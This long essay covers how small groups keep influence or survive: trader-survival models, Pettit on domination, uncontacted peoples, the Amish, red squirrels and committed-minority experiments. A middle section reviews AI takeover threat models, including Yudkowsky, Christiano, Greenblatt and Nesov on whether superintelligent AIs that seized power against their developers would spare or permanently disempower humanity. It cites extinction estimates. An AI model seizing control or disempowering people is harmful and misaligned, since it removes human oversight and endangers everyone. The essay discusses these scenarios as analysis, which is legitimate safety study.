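*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that, contrary to the hypothesis, survival and price impact are separate. Irrational traders can have a large effect on prices even when their wealth is negligible.

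We can describe the future as a list of possible *states*, such as a good harvest or a famine. A share in a farm is then a bundle of claims, each paying out in one state. The price of a claim depends on how likely its state is and how much people would value an extra unit of consumption in it. Economists often assume *logarithmic utility*, which makes an extra unit worth 1/*C* to someone who already consumes *C*.

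Suppose a trader buys a claim to 0.1 units of the harvest in one possible state. If that state is a good harvest of 100 units, everyone else still has 99.9, and the price of claims on it rises by 0.1%. If it is a famine with a harvest of 0.2 units, the purchase takes half the harvest, and the price doubles. The purchase also costs almost nothing when such a famine is very unlikely.

A 2004 draft of the paper has a worked example. A stock will pay a dividend *D* between 0 and 1, with probability density 2*D*, so very low dividends are rare. A bond pays 1 for certain, and the example measures all prices in bonds. If everyone has logarithmic utility and nobody is mistaken, the stock costs 0.5. Now add a trader who wants to consume

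(1 − δ) × the smaller of δ and *D*

With δ = 0.01, the trader takes 99% of the dividend if it is below 0.01, and about 0.01 otherwise. The draft's formulas give these results:

| δ | Chance of a dividend below δ | New trader's share of wealth | Stock price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.287 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 0.248 |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 0.249 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 0.250 |

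A trader with 0.03% of the wealth halves the stock's price, measured in bonds. When the dividend is tiny, the other traders receive only a small part of it, so they value a bond that still pays 1 extremely highly. At δ = 0.01, about 48% of the bond's value comes from states with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The stock pays almost nothing in those states, so its price falls sharply relative to the bond's.

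The example depends heavily on how low the others' consumption can fall. If they also had gardens that yielded 0.1 whatever the dividend, then with δ = 0.01 the new trader would lower the stock price only from 0.558 to 0.555.

### How long the effect lasts

The main model in the 2006 paper has two traders who each start with half of a stock. The stock pays one dividend, at a final date *T*, and the traders consume nothing until then. News about the dividend arrives at random. One trader knows the dividend's true average growth rate, while the other has the rate wrong by a fixed amount and never corrects the error.

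With logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader always loses their share, because the accurate trader holds the portfolio that grows fastest. Suppose the mistaken trader is a pessimist who underestimates yearly growth by *g*, and let σ be the volatility of the news. If good and bad news cancel out, the pessimist's wealth after *t* years, as a fraction of the other trader's, is

*x* = exp(−*g*²*t* / 2σ²)

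and the stock price, as a fraction of what it would be without the pessimist, is

(1 + *x*) / (1 + *x* exp(*g*(*T* − *t*)))

The term exp(*g*(*T* − *t*)) is why the effect outlasts the wealth. The two traders disagree about every remaining year, and the disagreement compounds. Here is what happens with one of the draft's sets of numbers, in which *T* is 50 years, σ is 15% and *g* is 9 percentage points:

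| Years passed | Pessimist's share of wealth | Fall in stock price due to the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 14% | 83% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 40 | 0.07% | 0.1% |

After 20 years, a trader with less than 3% of the wealth still lowers the price by more than a quarter. But the effect fades and is nearly gone well before the final date. It also requires extraordinary pessimism. True growth in this example is 5% a year, but for decades the pessimist keeps expecting the dividend to shrink by 4% a year. Traders with smaller errors lose their share much more slowly. With an error of 2 percentage points, a trader would take about 500 years to fall from half the wealth to 1%.

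A 2003 version of the paper distinguishes relative extinction from absolute extinction, in which a trader's consumption itself goes to zero as the horizon lengthens. The pessimist in the table approaches both kinds of extinction but still affects the price.

Friedman's claim that mistaken traders lose their wealth can fail too. If both traders are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, the one with accurate beliefs holds less stock than would make their wealth grow fastest. A mild optimist holds more, so their wealth grows faster and they end up with nearly everything. A strong optimist holds too much and loses their share. They have no lasting effect on the price, because they bet on states in which everyone has plenty and an extra unit of wealth matters little.

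*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes another way unskilled traders can survive. Disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of impulsive ones, so discipline pays best when it is rare. Impulsive traders do better when disciplined ones keep prices sensible. In Zhang's numerical example, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders and 62.5% impulsive ones. The same advantage of rarity keeps yeast cells making their enzyme. Cheaper algorithmic and AI trading would raise the disciplined share, but would eliminate impulsive traders only if its cost advantage were large enough. Zhang's model doesn't include prices, so we can't use it to determine what the survivors influence.

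### When selection works

The 2006 model makes the strange assumption that nobody consumes anything until the end. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) let people consume throughout an infinite future and asked when the market selection hypothesis holds in general.

If traders' forecasts keep diverging, either of two conditions is enough to make the less accurate trader lose both their share and their effect on prices. One is that total output stays between two fixed positive limits. The other is that *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how much people dislike gambling a given percentage of their consumption, has an upper limit.

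For example, suppose the accurate trader thinks a state is 1,000 times as likely as the mistaken trader does. They trade until an extra unit of consumption in that state is worth 1,000 times as much to the mistaken trader. With logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader then consumes a thousandth of what the accurate trader does. But if each further unit of consumption cuts the value of the next by the same factor, about 2.7, relative risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer. The mistaken trader then consumes only about 7 units less than the accurate trader, or about 496.5 out of a total of 1,000.

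If relative risk aversion has no limit, the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the disagreement does. In one family of cases, constant relative risk aversion is the exact dividing line, and any increase with wealth, however slow, lets the mistaken trader keep a share. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people become more averse to gambles over a given percentage of their wealth as they get richer, which is an empirical question.

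Price impact depends on how much a trader's share of consumption fluctuates, not on how large it is. In one of the paper's examples, output grows forever but also swings up and down by a limited amount. The mistaken trader's consumption stays within a fixed range, so their share goes to zero, but they still absorb half of each swing. The other trader minds a swing of one unit as much when rich as when poor, so bearing only half of each swing changes what they will pay for protection against it.

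A trader can also survive without influencing prices. If risk aversion rises fast enough, each trader ends up with half of total consumption. The mistaken trader then affects prices only if the disagreement keeps changing at a rate that doesn't fade. A trader who is slowly learning the truth could therefore have half of total consumption and no lasting effect on prices.

The pessimist has a lasting effect on prices in the 2006 model, even though relative risk aversion is constant there and the 2009 result would rule out such an effect. The 2009 paper attributes the difference to its stricter definition of price impact and to allowing consumption before the final date.

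Cvitanić and Malamud (2010) show in *Price Impact and Portfolio Impact* that Friedman was nearly right about models like the 2006 one. Traders affect the reward the market offers for bearing risk exactly when their future share of wealth has a non-negligible market value today. A share that is almost certain to be worthless can still have such a value if it pays off in a catastrophe. With constant relative risk aversion, continuous consumption and stocks that pay regular dividends, traders' effect disappears along with their share, because very distant dividends contribute little to a stock's price. The exceptions are assets that make a single payment far in the future, such as very long bonds.

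Majumdar (2026) calculates the size of this exception in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*. A pessimist starts with 5% of consumption and gradually becomes less pessimistic, but too slowly to avoid eventually losing their share. The pessimist's beliefs have a weight of 5.8% in the price of a 10-year bond and 6.7% in the price of a 30-year bond, and they raise the 30-year bond's price by 1.8%. The weight approaches 100% as the payment date moves infinitely far into the future, but by Majumdar's formula it would reach 50% only for a bond lasting about 2,000 years.

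Majumdar also finds that optimistic and pessimistic errors both reduce an investor's share of wealth, but cancel out in their effect on the bond's price.

### Affecting other traders

With three or more traders, a trader who has almost no wealth and no effect on prices can also change what another trader holds. In an example from Cvitanić and Malamud, an extremist bets on outcomes so good that they almost never happen, and cares about what the market would be like if they did. The trader with almost no wealth, a moderate, would be rich enough in some of those outcomes to matter, so the extremist takes this into account when choosing a portfolio.

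The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the extremist is also losing their share of the wealth. Another trader ends up with nearly all of it and can ignore them both.

### From mistaken beliefs to costly values

The same mathematics often applies to people who know the odds and accept a loss for the sake of something they value. Kogan and colleagues point out in their 2006 model that a trader with wrong beliefs behaves exactly like one with correct beliefs who cares more about consumption in some states than in others. For example, a religious community that must feed strangers during a famine may know that a famine has a 1% chance, but value a unit of grain then ten times as much as its other needs would imply. It will buy the same claims as a community that has no such duty but thinks famine is ten times as likely relative to other outcomes. Every year it will pay for protection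 that it usually doesn't need, and it will lose wealth to its neighbours. Under the conditions of the 2006 model, it could still affect the price of grain long after its share of wealth had become tiny.

Most costly values don't have this form. A community that rests one day a week doesn't want anything special in a catastrophe, and neither do investors who avoid polluting companies. *Green Shields* (2025) models such investors as getting extra satisfaction from holding shares in sustainable firms, in proportion to the number they hold. If all investors are equally averse to risk, the amount this group adds to the price of those shares is proportional to its fraction of all investors. A group that makes up 1% of investors has 1% of the effect it would have if everyone agreed with it.

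That value has a small cost. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Baker, Egan and Sarkar that investors will pay about 0.2 percentage points more in fees for funds with environmental and social aims. If they pay that every year and nothing else differs, their wealth relative to other investors' halves in about 350 years. Their effect on prices shrinks roughly in proportion.

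In election betting, too, traders with a small share of the money usually move prices only slightly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits. A group with 1% of the money whose forecast is 20 points too high would raise the price by 0.2 points.

The owner of a tiny fortune doesn't get to choose its effect, even where that effect is large. The famine-minded community has a say only in the sense that the price of grain would be different if the community wanted something else. But its effect comes from buying claims, which makes those claims more expensive for the community itself. If a trader sets out to move a price, others can profit by moving it back. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models an outsider who pushes a price from 0.50 to 0.55. Traders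 who think the new price is too high then sell, and the price starts to fall.

The models of Kogan and colleagues also take total output as given, so a change in prices can affect only who gets what. In a real economy, expensive grain would lead farmers to plant more, so the community might have a wider effect than it does in these models.

However, these models assume that everyone pays what they owe. A trader with a tiny fortune has the greatest effect by buying claims that pay out when everyone else is desperate, which is also when the others have the most reason to refuse to pay. If traders expect a refusal, the claims are worthless from the start, and buying them has no effect.

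## Survival by a stronger party's restraint

Some small groups have no enforceable claims, no deciding votes and nothing that others need to buy from them. They have a *tolerated existence*: they survive because a stronger party chooses not to take what they use. For example, a family that camps without a lease at the edge of a large estate might live there comfortably for generations and never meet the landowner. But the family's only protection is the landowner's restraint, because no court will help it keep the field if the landowner wants it back.

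The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, would say that the landowner *dominates* the family. To be dominated is to be subject to another's will, even if the other is benevolent. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of doors that are all open. Pettit objects that a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them at will, so that people walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. A Roman slave with a kindly master was in this position, as is an employee whose boss can fire them for any reason. The boss may be generous, and may even wish not to have the power, but the employee still depends on the boss's goodwill.

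A party can have power over others without dominating them in this sense. A government that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but it doesn't dominate them if they can effectively contest its decisions and remove it from office. The degree of domination depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the stronger party to interfere. The landowner would dominate the family less if evicting them meant a serious fight.

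A group can have a say and still live under domination. Suppose a family asks a landowner not to dam a stream, and the landowner agrees. The family has a say, because the landowner would have built the dam if the family had wanted one. But it keeps that say only as long as the landowner chooses to listen.

### Uncontacted peoples

Many Indigenous peoples who avoid outsiders live much like this. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by an organisation that campaigns for their rights, lists at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries. Of these, 187 live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. The most numerous, the Mashco Piro of Peru, have about 750 members, roughly one in 11 million of the world's people. In 2000 the organisation estimated that there were only 70 such peoples and groups, but the increase reflects better records rather than growing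 populations. AP's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) describes the survey as an attempt at one of the broadest counts yet.

These peoples know that outsiders exist and choose to stay away from them, often because earlier encounters harmed them. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people.

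Outsiders want much of the land these groups live on. According to Survival International, logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and drug traffickers more than 30%, while missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. It warns that over 90 groups will be wiped out within ten years if these activities continue. This warning is a campaigning organisation's judgement rather than a statistical forecast, but death rates from disease make it believable that a small group could disappear very quickly.

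Brazil protects some of these groups by recognising the land they live on. Recognition goes through several stages and ends when the government formally demarcates the territory. Of the 124 Brazilian groups, 88 live on land with at least partial recognition. Together with their Indigenous neighbours, they occupy 75 million hectares of rainforest, or about 9% of Brazil. The other 36 groups have no protected land.

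The inhabitants may have had no contact with the officials who protect them. In 1998 Massaco became the first territory that Brazil fully recognised solely for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen. In some places, officials know a people only from footprints, abandoned shelters and traps.

This makes the protection easy to undermine. Survival International says that officials under President Jair Bolsonaro conspired to suppress evidence of uncontacted people in the Ituna Itatá territory to open it to cattle ranchers. An uncontacted people can't prove that it exists without giving up the isolation it wants to keep. It also can't agree to a mine or a road, or bargain over the terms. Survival International argues that international law forbids outsiders to do anything on such a people's land, because the law requires consent that nobody can obtain. Indigenous neighbours and campaigners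 can make that argument in court, but the uncontacted people can't tell them what to ask for.

The Sentinelese do more to protect themselves. They live alone on North Sentinel, an island in the Indian Ocean about the size of Manhattan, and have turned visitors away for at least 140 years. In 2006 they killed two men who had been fishing illegally nearby and whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. The Indian authorities also keep people away, and in 2025 they arrested a would-be social media influencer who had landed briefly.

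The Sentinelese can deter a missionary with arrows, but they can't hold off the Indian state. Officials repeatedly attempted contact from the 1960s to the late 1990s. In 1974 they brought a film crew and left gifts on the shore, including a doll and a live pig. The islanders speared both and shot one of the filmmakers in the thigh, yet the missions continued for another two decades. The Sentinelese now have a say over contact, because officials would presumably respond if the islanders began to welcome visitors, but they have no part in deciding how India patrols the waters, whom it prosecutes, or whether the policy continues.

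### The cost of a little sunlight

Some AI researchers think that humanity as a whole could end up in a similar position if someone builds a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in response to optimists who say that such an AI would leave us alone because the solar system has so much else to offer.

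Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a *Dyson sphere*. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to pass through. The Earth's disc has an area of π*r*², where *r* is its radius, and sunlight at our distance *d* is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The fraction that reaches us is

*r*² / 4*d*² = (6,400 km)² / (4 × (150 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

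or 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need a reason to want to, and so would the AI.

People might not be able to secure the sunlight they need by working for the AI, even if both sides would gain from the trade. Under the law of *comparative advantage*, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the law but notes that it assumes both countries continue to exist. Suppose a field can either feed one worker who produces $10 worth of goods a day or hold machines that produce $500 worth. The machines' owner might gain from trading with the worker but would gain more by taking the field. When cars replaced horses, horses could still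 pull carts, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such an AI because they profit from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly. If a company's AI were content to sit in the woods with a solar panel, the company would consider that AI a failure and build another.

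The essay argues only that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare us. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the AI would be indifferent. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

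### Is slight concern enough?

If sparing humanity takes so few of an AI's resources, even a slight wish to do it might be enough. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2023 in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against humans would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

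Ryan Greenblatt makes a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. The main drawback for them of keeping people alive would then be delay, because unrestrained industrial growth could boil the oceans. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

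Yudkowsky's fraction was of a different total, the output of one star. Delay puts some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding. By one estimate, about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, and one is lost every few years. A year's delay would then lose less than one part in 4 billion.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would be too weak at about 20%. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and other dangers, he estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He makes clear that these are guesses. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10–15%.

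A slight motive to spare humans could fail because the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of what it wanted by delaying a month, more than 800,000 times the billionth that a patient AI would lose. The AI might also never get round to acting on such a minor wish, as often happens with people. If several AIs were racing each other for resources, one that delayed a few days could lose much of its eventual share, even if the AIs as a group lost almost nothing. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

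Soares doubts that an AI would have the motive. He thinks that making an AI care even a little about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share our values. Christiano replies that minds tend to have messy preferences and that there are many ways for them to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. They disagree about how AIs acquire their values, which calculations about sunlight can't resolve.

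### Comfortable and powerless

If this kind of concern prevailed, people might live very well without ever regaining control. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), considers this the likely outcome if companies soon build AIs that can develop technology without human help. Humanity would survive on a tiny share of the reachable matter and energy. People would live as well as those resources allowed, but could never obtain a much larger share.

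Nesov explains this by comparing it to how people treat animals. People now let species die out mostly when preserving them is expensive or difficult, and they treat farm animals badly because they profit from them. A mature superintelligence would need few resources to keep humans alive and would gain nothing by exploiting them, so neither reason would apply. It would still need some concern for humans to preserve them. Nesov thinks training on human writing might give it about as much concern as people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people wouldn't let die if they could save it easily and safely.

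In the discussion below the post, Nesov gives a chance of about 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the reachable universe, and 1% to outcomes that distort humanity against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for comfortable powerlessness. The AIs would also have to keep people from doing harm, perhaps by giving them no direct access to the physical world. People could live as they liked within their allotment but couldn't affect anything outside it.

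The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that people should refuse such a future. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that an AI able to harm us would dominate us even if it were certain never to want to.

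Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also imply that we should hope God doesn't exist, since God would have power over us that we couldn't resist or remove. Anyone who would welcome God must therefore reject some step in the argument. This is a fair challenge to the idea that domination is always bad enough to avoid. But the God in Luck's comparison is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and might find out too late to do anything about it.

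### What restraint depends on

What a stronger party gives up by sparing a group can change even if the group does nothing. India leaves North Sentinel alone, which means giving up the use of one small island. On Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, India is planning a huge development with an industrial port, although most of the Shompen who live there also reject contact. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in a forest, and sparing it now means giving up the valuable nickel underneath.

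Restraint is itself also a competitive disadvantage, because an AI that leaves the Earth its sunlight has slightly less energy to grow with than a rival that takes everything. If this reduced its growth by 4.5 parts in ten billion each generation, its odds against the rival would take about 5 billion generations to fall tenfold. Ordinary competition would therefore hardly penalise restraint, but a race in which the first to arrive takes everything could penalise it severely.

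A commenter on Nesov's post calls the arrangement "a very fragile equilibrium", arguing that AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. The range in between looks wider than the commenter suggests, at least for patient AIs. By Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people could keep them alive, and one that spent a thousandth, a million times as much, would still have 99.9% left for other purposes.

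The arrangement may be fragile over time, though, because a single lapse could be fatal. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the stronger party stops caring:

| Yearly chance that restraint ends | Still in place after 100 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

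A government that changes hands every few years might be near the top of this table. Nesov argues that even slight concern would last indefinitely if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to prevent their values from drifting. But any mistake in what they cared about could then last just as long.

The stronger party also decides what counts as preserving the group. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Nesov mentions an option that takes even fewer resources, in which the AI lets everyone die and recreates humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Soares observes that people who set out to preserve nature might also alter it to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that treated us the same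 way could preserve something that only resembled humanity. More concern for us wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it might make the AI more eager to improve us.

Something like this happened on a small scale to the Juma, a people of the Brazilian Amazon. In 1964, gunmen hired by local colonists killed at least 60 of them. Missionaries were in contact with them from 1967, and by 1998 only six Juma remained. The government's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, was supposed to protect their land, but it moved all six to another people's territory more than 500 kilometres away. Two died there. The other four, a father and his three daughters, returned in 2013. The father died of COVID-19 in 2021, leaving only the three sisters. One of them, Mandeí Juma, told Survival International that taking her elderly aunt off her land had been like ending her life. Mandeí now works for FUNAI, monitoring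 the land of peoples who are still uncontacted.

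## Growing back and persuading the majority

A group with no influence today may gain some later if it survives. A niche is useful in the way a financial *option* is, which lets its owner buy something later at a price fixed now. An option can be valuable even when there is no point in using it today, because conditions may change before it expires.

For a group in a niche, much depends on whether an opportunity to expand comes before the niche fails. Suppose that in any year there is a small chance *q* of an opportunity and a small chance *x* of failure, and that neither changes over time. The opportunity then comes first with a probability of about

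*q* / (*q* + *x*)

If opportunities come once every 1,000 years on average and the niche lasts 100 years on average, the group has a 9% chance of surviving until one comes. If the niche lasts 1,000 years on average, the chance is 50%.

A small group could have an opportunity to grow faster than the majority, benefit from a change that removes its disadvantage, or persuade other people to join it.

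### Growing faster than everyone else

The Amish are Christian communities in North America that travel by horse and buggy, dress plainly and restrict their use of technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that the horse-and-buggy Amish numbered 421,200 in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. That equals about 0.12% of the US population, though some of them live in Canada. According to the college, their number doubles about every 20 years.

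Almost all of this growth comes from children born Amish. In Yu's *Q&A* (2026), the Penn State demographer Cory Anderson says that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 nationally, and that about 85% of people born Amish stay. About 5.2 of the 6.1 children remain Amish, so each generation is roughly 2.6 times as large as the last. The growth would stop if only a third of the children stayed.

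A legal exemption may help the Amish keep their children in the community. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade, at about age 14, although state law required attendance until 16. The parents believed that high school would draw their children away from the community, and the Court accepted that compulsory attendance threatened the Amish way of life.

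The ruling gave the Amish no power over anybody else's schools, but such an exemption can have a large effect later. If it raised the proportion of children who stay Amish from 80% to 85%, there would be about 50% more Amish after seven generations than without it. The exemption's actual effect is hard to know, because close families and a separate dialect presumably keep people in as well.

Leaving school at 14 and avoiding much of modern technology shut the Amish out of most highly paid work. Their way of life therefore lowers their income per person, but it doesn't reduce the number of children they have, and it helps them grow as a share of the population. Even their share of all income could grow while their income per person fell further behind. If Amish income per person dropped by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, but their numbers grew by 3.5% a year and the rest of the population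 stayed the same size, their total income would still gain on the rest by about 2.5% a year.

This works because people don't need a high income to have a large family. In Bostrom's world of uploads, someone would have to pay for the computing power each new copy needs, so a way of life that reduced income would also reduce the number of offspring. A value that reduces every kind of growth that matters can't spread in this way. For instance, a celibate religious order whose members take a vow of poverty can survive only by recruiting.

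How far could growth alone take the Amish? If 421,200 people keep doubling every 20 years, they will reach the present US population of about 342 million after

20 × log₂(342 million / 421,200) ≈ 193 years

The answer depends on the pace, and the college's own estimates suggest that growth has recently been slower than its rule of thumb:

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Time to reach 342 million |
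|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 20 years | 193 years |
| Average for 2017–2026 | 22 years | 215 years |
| 2025–2026 | 28 years | 272 years |

A single year's estimate is unreliable, so the last row may mean little. All of these figures assume that Amish women will go on having about six children for another seven generations or more, so none of them is a forecast. Anderson notes that nearly all other American populations had fewer children over time, reaching just over two per woman by the 1930s, and that nobody has rigorously explained why a few groups were different. It's hard to be confident that a pattern will last for two centuries if we don't know what causes it.

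Land is another limit. Steve Nolt, who directs the college's centre for Amish studies, explains in WVXU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy* (2024) that older settlements become crowded and that land prices have pushed many families out of farming since the 1980s. In many places only a minority of Amish families still farm. So far the Amish have adapted by opening small businesses and moving. They founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and no existing settlement dissolved.

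The Amish would also have to change as they became a larger part of the country. They avoid holding public office, and while they are one person in 800, other people can fill the posts. If they were half the population, either the other half would govern them or they would have to give up the rule. The majority might also become less generous with exemptions long before then, because exempting 0.1% of schoolchildren has little effect on a state, while exempting 30% would change its whole workforce.

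### When the rival loses its advantage

A species can also expand from a refuge without becoming better at competing, if its rival declines. Ireland's red squirrels have done this over the past two decades.

People introduced the grey squirrel, a North American species, to Ireland in 1911, releasing it in County Longford. It then spread until only a few areas in the west were free of it, according to Ulster Wildlife's *Squirrel and pine marten presence/absence survey 2019 report* (2020). Greys can use food that red squirrels can't, and they carry squirrelpox, a virus that usually kills reds but doesn't make greys ill. Reds disappeared from many Irish forests but remained quite widespread overall.

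By then, the pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel that eats both kinds of squirrel, had nearly vanished from most of Ireland. Persecution had reduced it to the western coastal counties. University of Galway's *2019 all ireland squirrel and pine marten survey launched* dates the marten's legal protection to 1976 in the Republic and 1985 in Northern Ireland, and says the species began to recover afterward.

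In *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, Twining, Lawton and colleagues (2022) compared maps of the three species from surveys between 2007 and 2019. In those 12 years the marten's range tripled, the red squirrel's grew by 52% and the grey squirrel's shrank by 41%. Both native species expanded from the west. Greys vanished from 85% of the 10-kilometre squares they had shared with martens in 2007.

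Surveys of this kind depend partly on sightings by the public, so a species can seem to spread because more people are looking for it. But that wouldn't explain why the greys declined. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence from Scotland in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*. They put out 223 baited feeders with glue strips that collected hair from visiting animals. Where martens used the woods most, the researchers found grey squirrels at fewer sites and reds at more. The likely reason is that reds evolved alongside martens and avoid them better, while greys come from forests without a similar predator.

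The competition equations that described the shallow-rooted and deep-rooted plants show why the reds couldn't have grown back from the west earlier. A few red squirrels entering a wood full of greys can multiply only if the number of greys is below 1/α₁₂ of the number they reach when left alone. If each grey slows the reds' growth 25% more than it slows the growth of other greys, this threshold is 80%, so the reds can't increase while the greys are left alone. If martens keep the greys below the threshold and take few reds, the reds begin to recover. The greys still eat better and carry the virus, but they no longer have an overall advantage.

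Red squirrels did nothing to bring this about, and they benefited from the law protecting martens only because some reds were still there when the martens returned. Their recovery is also incomplete. Colin Lawton, a zoologist at the University of Galway, says in Belfast Media's *Now's your chance to take part in red squirrel and pine marten* (2026) that greys had almost disappeared from 10 midland counties by 2019 but are still spreading in the south and northwest. They do especially well in cities, where martens are very rare. Martens don't help reds everywhere, either. *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* reports that martens made red squirrels less likely to occur in conifer plantations. The benefit of having fewer greys still far outweighed this harm.

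People can also deliberately change the conditions of competition, for example by passing a law that closes every shop on Sundays. A group too small to pass such a law on its own has to wait until others want it too.

### How many people does it take to persuade the rest?

A group could grow much faster by converting other people than by raising children. Researchers have tried to find out how many *committed* people it takes to persuade a majority, meaning people who always promote one position and never change their own minds.

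*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) presents a simple model in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, one person states an opinion to another. If the listener already holds it, both people drop the other opinion. Otherwise, the listener then holds both. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority, who always say A. If the minority is larger than about 10% of the population, everyone soon adopts A.

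If the minority is smaller than that, A still wins eventually, but only through a huge run of luck. The waiting time grows exponentially with the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the waiting time. If a town of 100 would take a million rounds of conversation, a town of 200 would take about a trillion.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people. The researchers recruited 194 participants online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both a picture of a face. Each pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

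The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In the groups with smaller minorities, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the groups where the minority made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% had switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

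The threshold comes from what people remember of their recent encounters. If few of those encounters involved the new name, anyone who tries it soon meets people using the old one and goes back. With a large enough minority, some people hear the new name often enough to switch, and others then hear it from them too. In the researchers' model, people with shorter memories switch more easily. Population size barely affects the percentage needed, so a country would need about the same percentage as a group of 24, but vastly more people. The researchers don't expect 25% to be a universal figure.

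Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with AI language models. Pairs of agents had to choose the same letter, Q or M, and each agent remembered its last few games. Agents with no history chose the letters about equally often, but groups starting from scratch usually settled on M. The researchers therefore call M the stronger convention. They then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. This is how many it took to reverse the agreement:

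| Model | Group size | To replace Q, the weaker convention | To replace M, the stronger convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might behave differently. But the results suggest that the threshold depends heavily on what the rest of the group already leans towards. A group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q with no minority pushing them, but it took 10 committed agents to move them off M.

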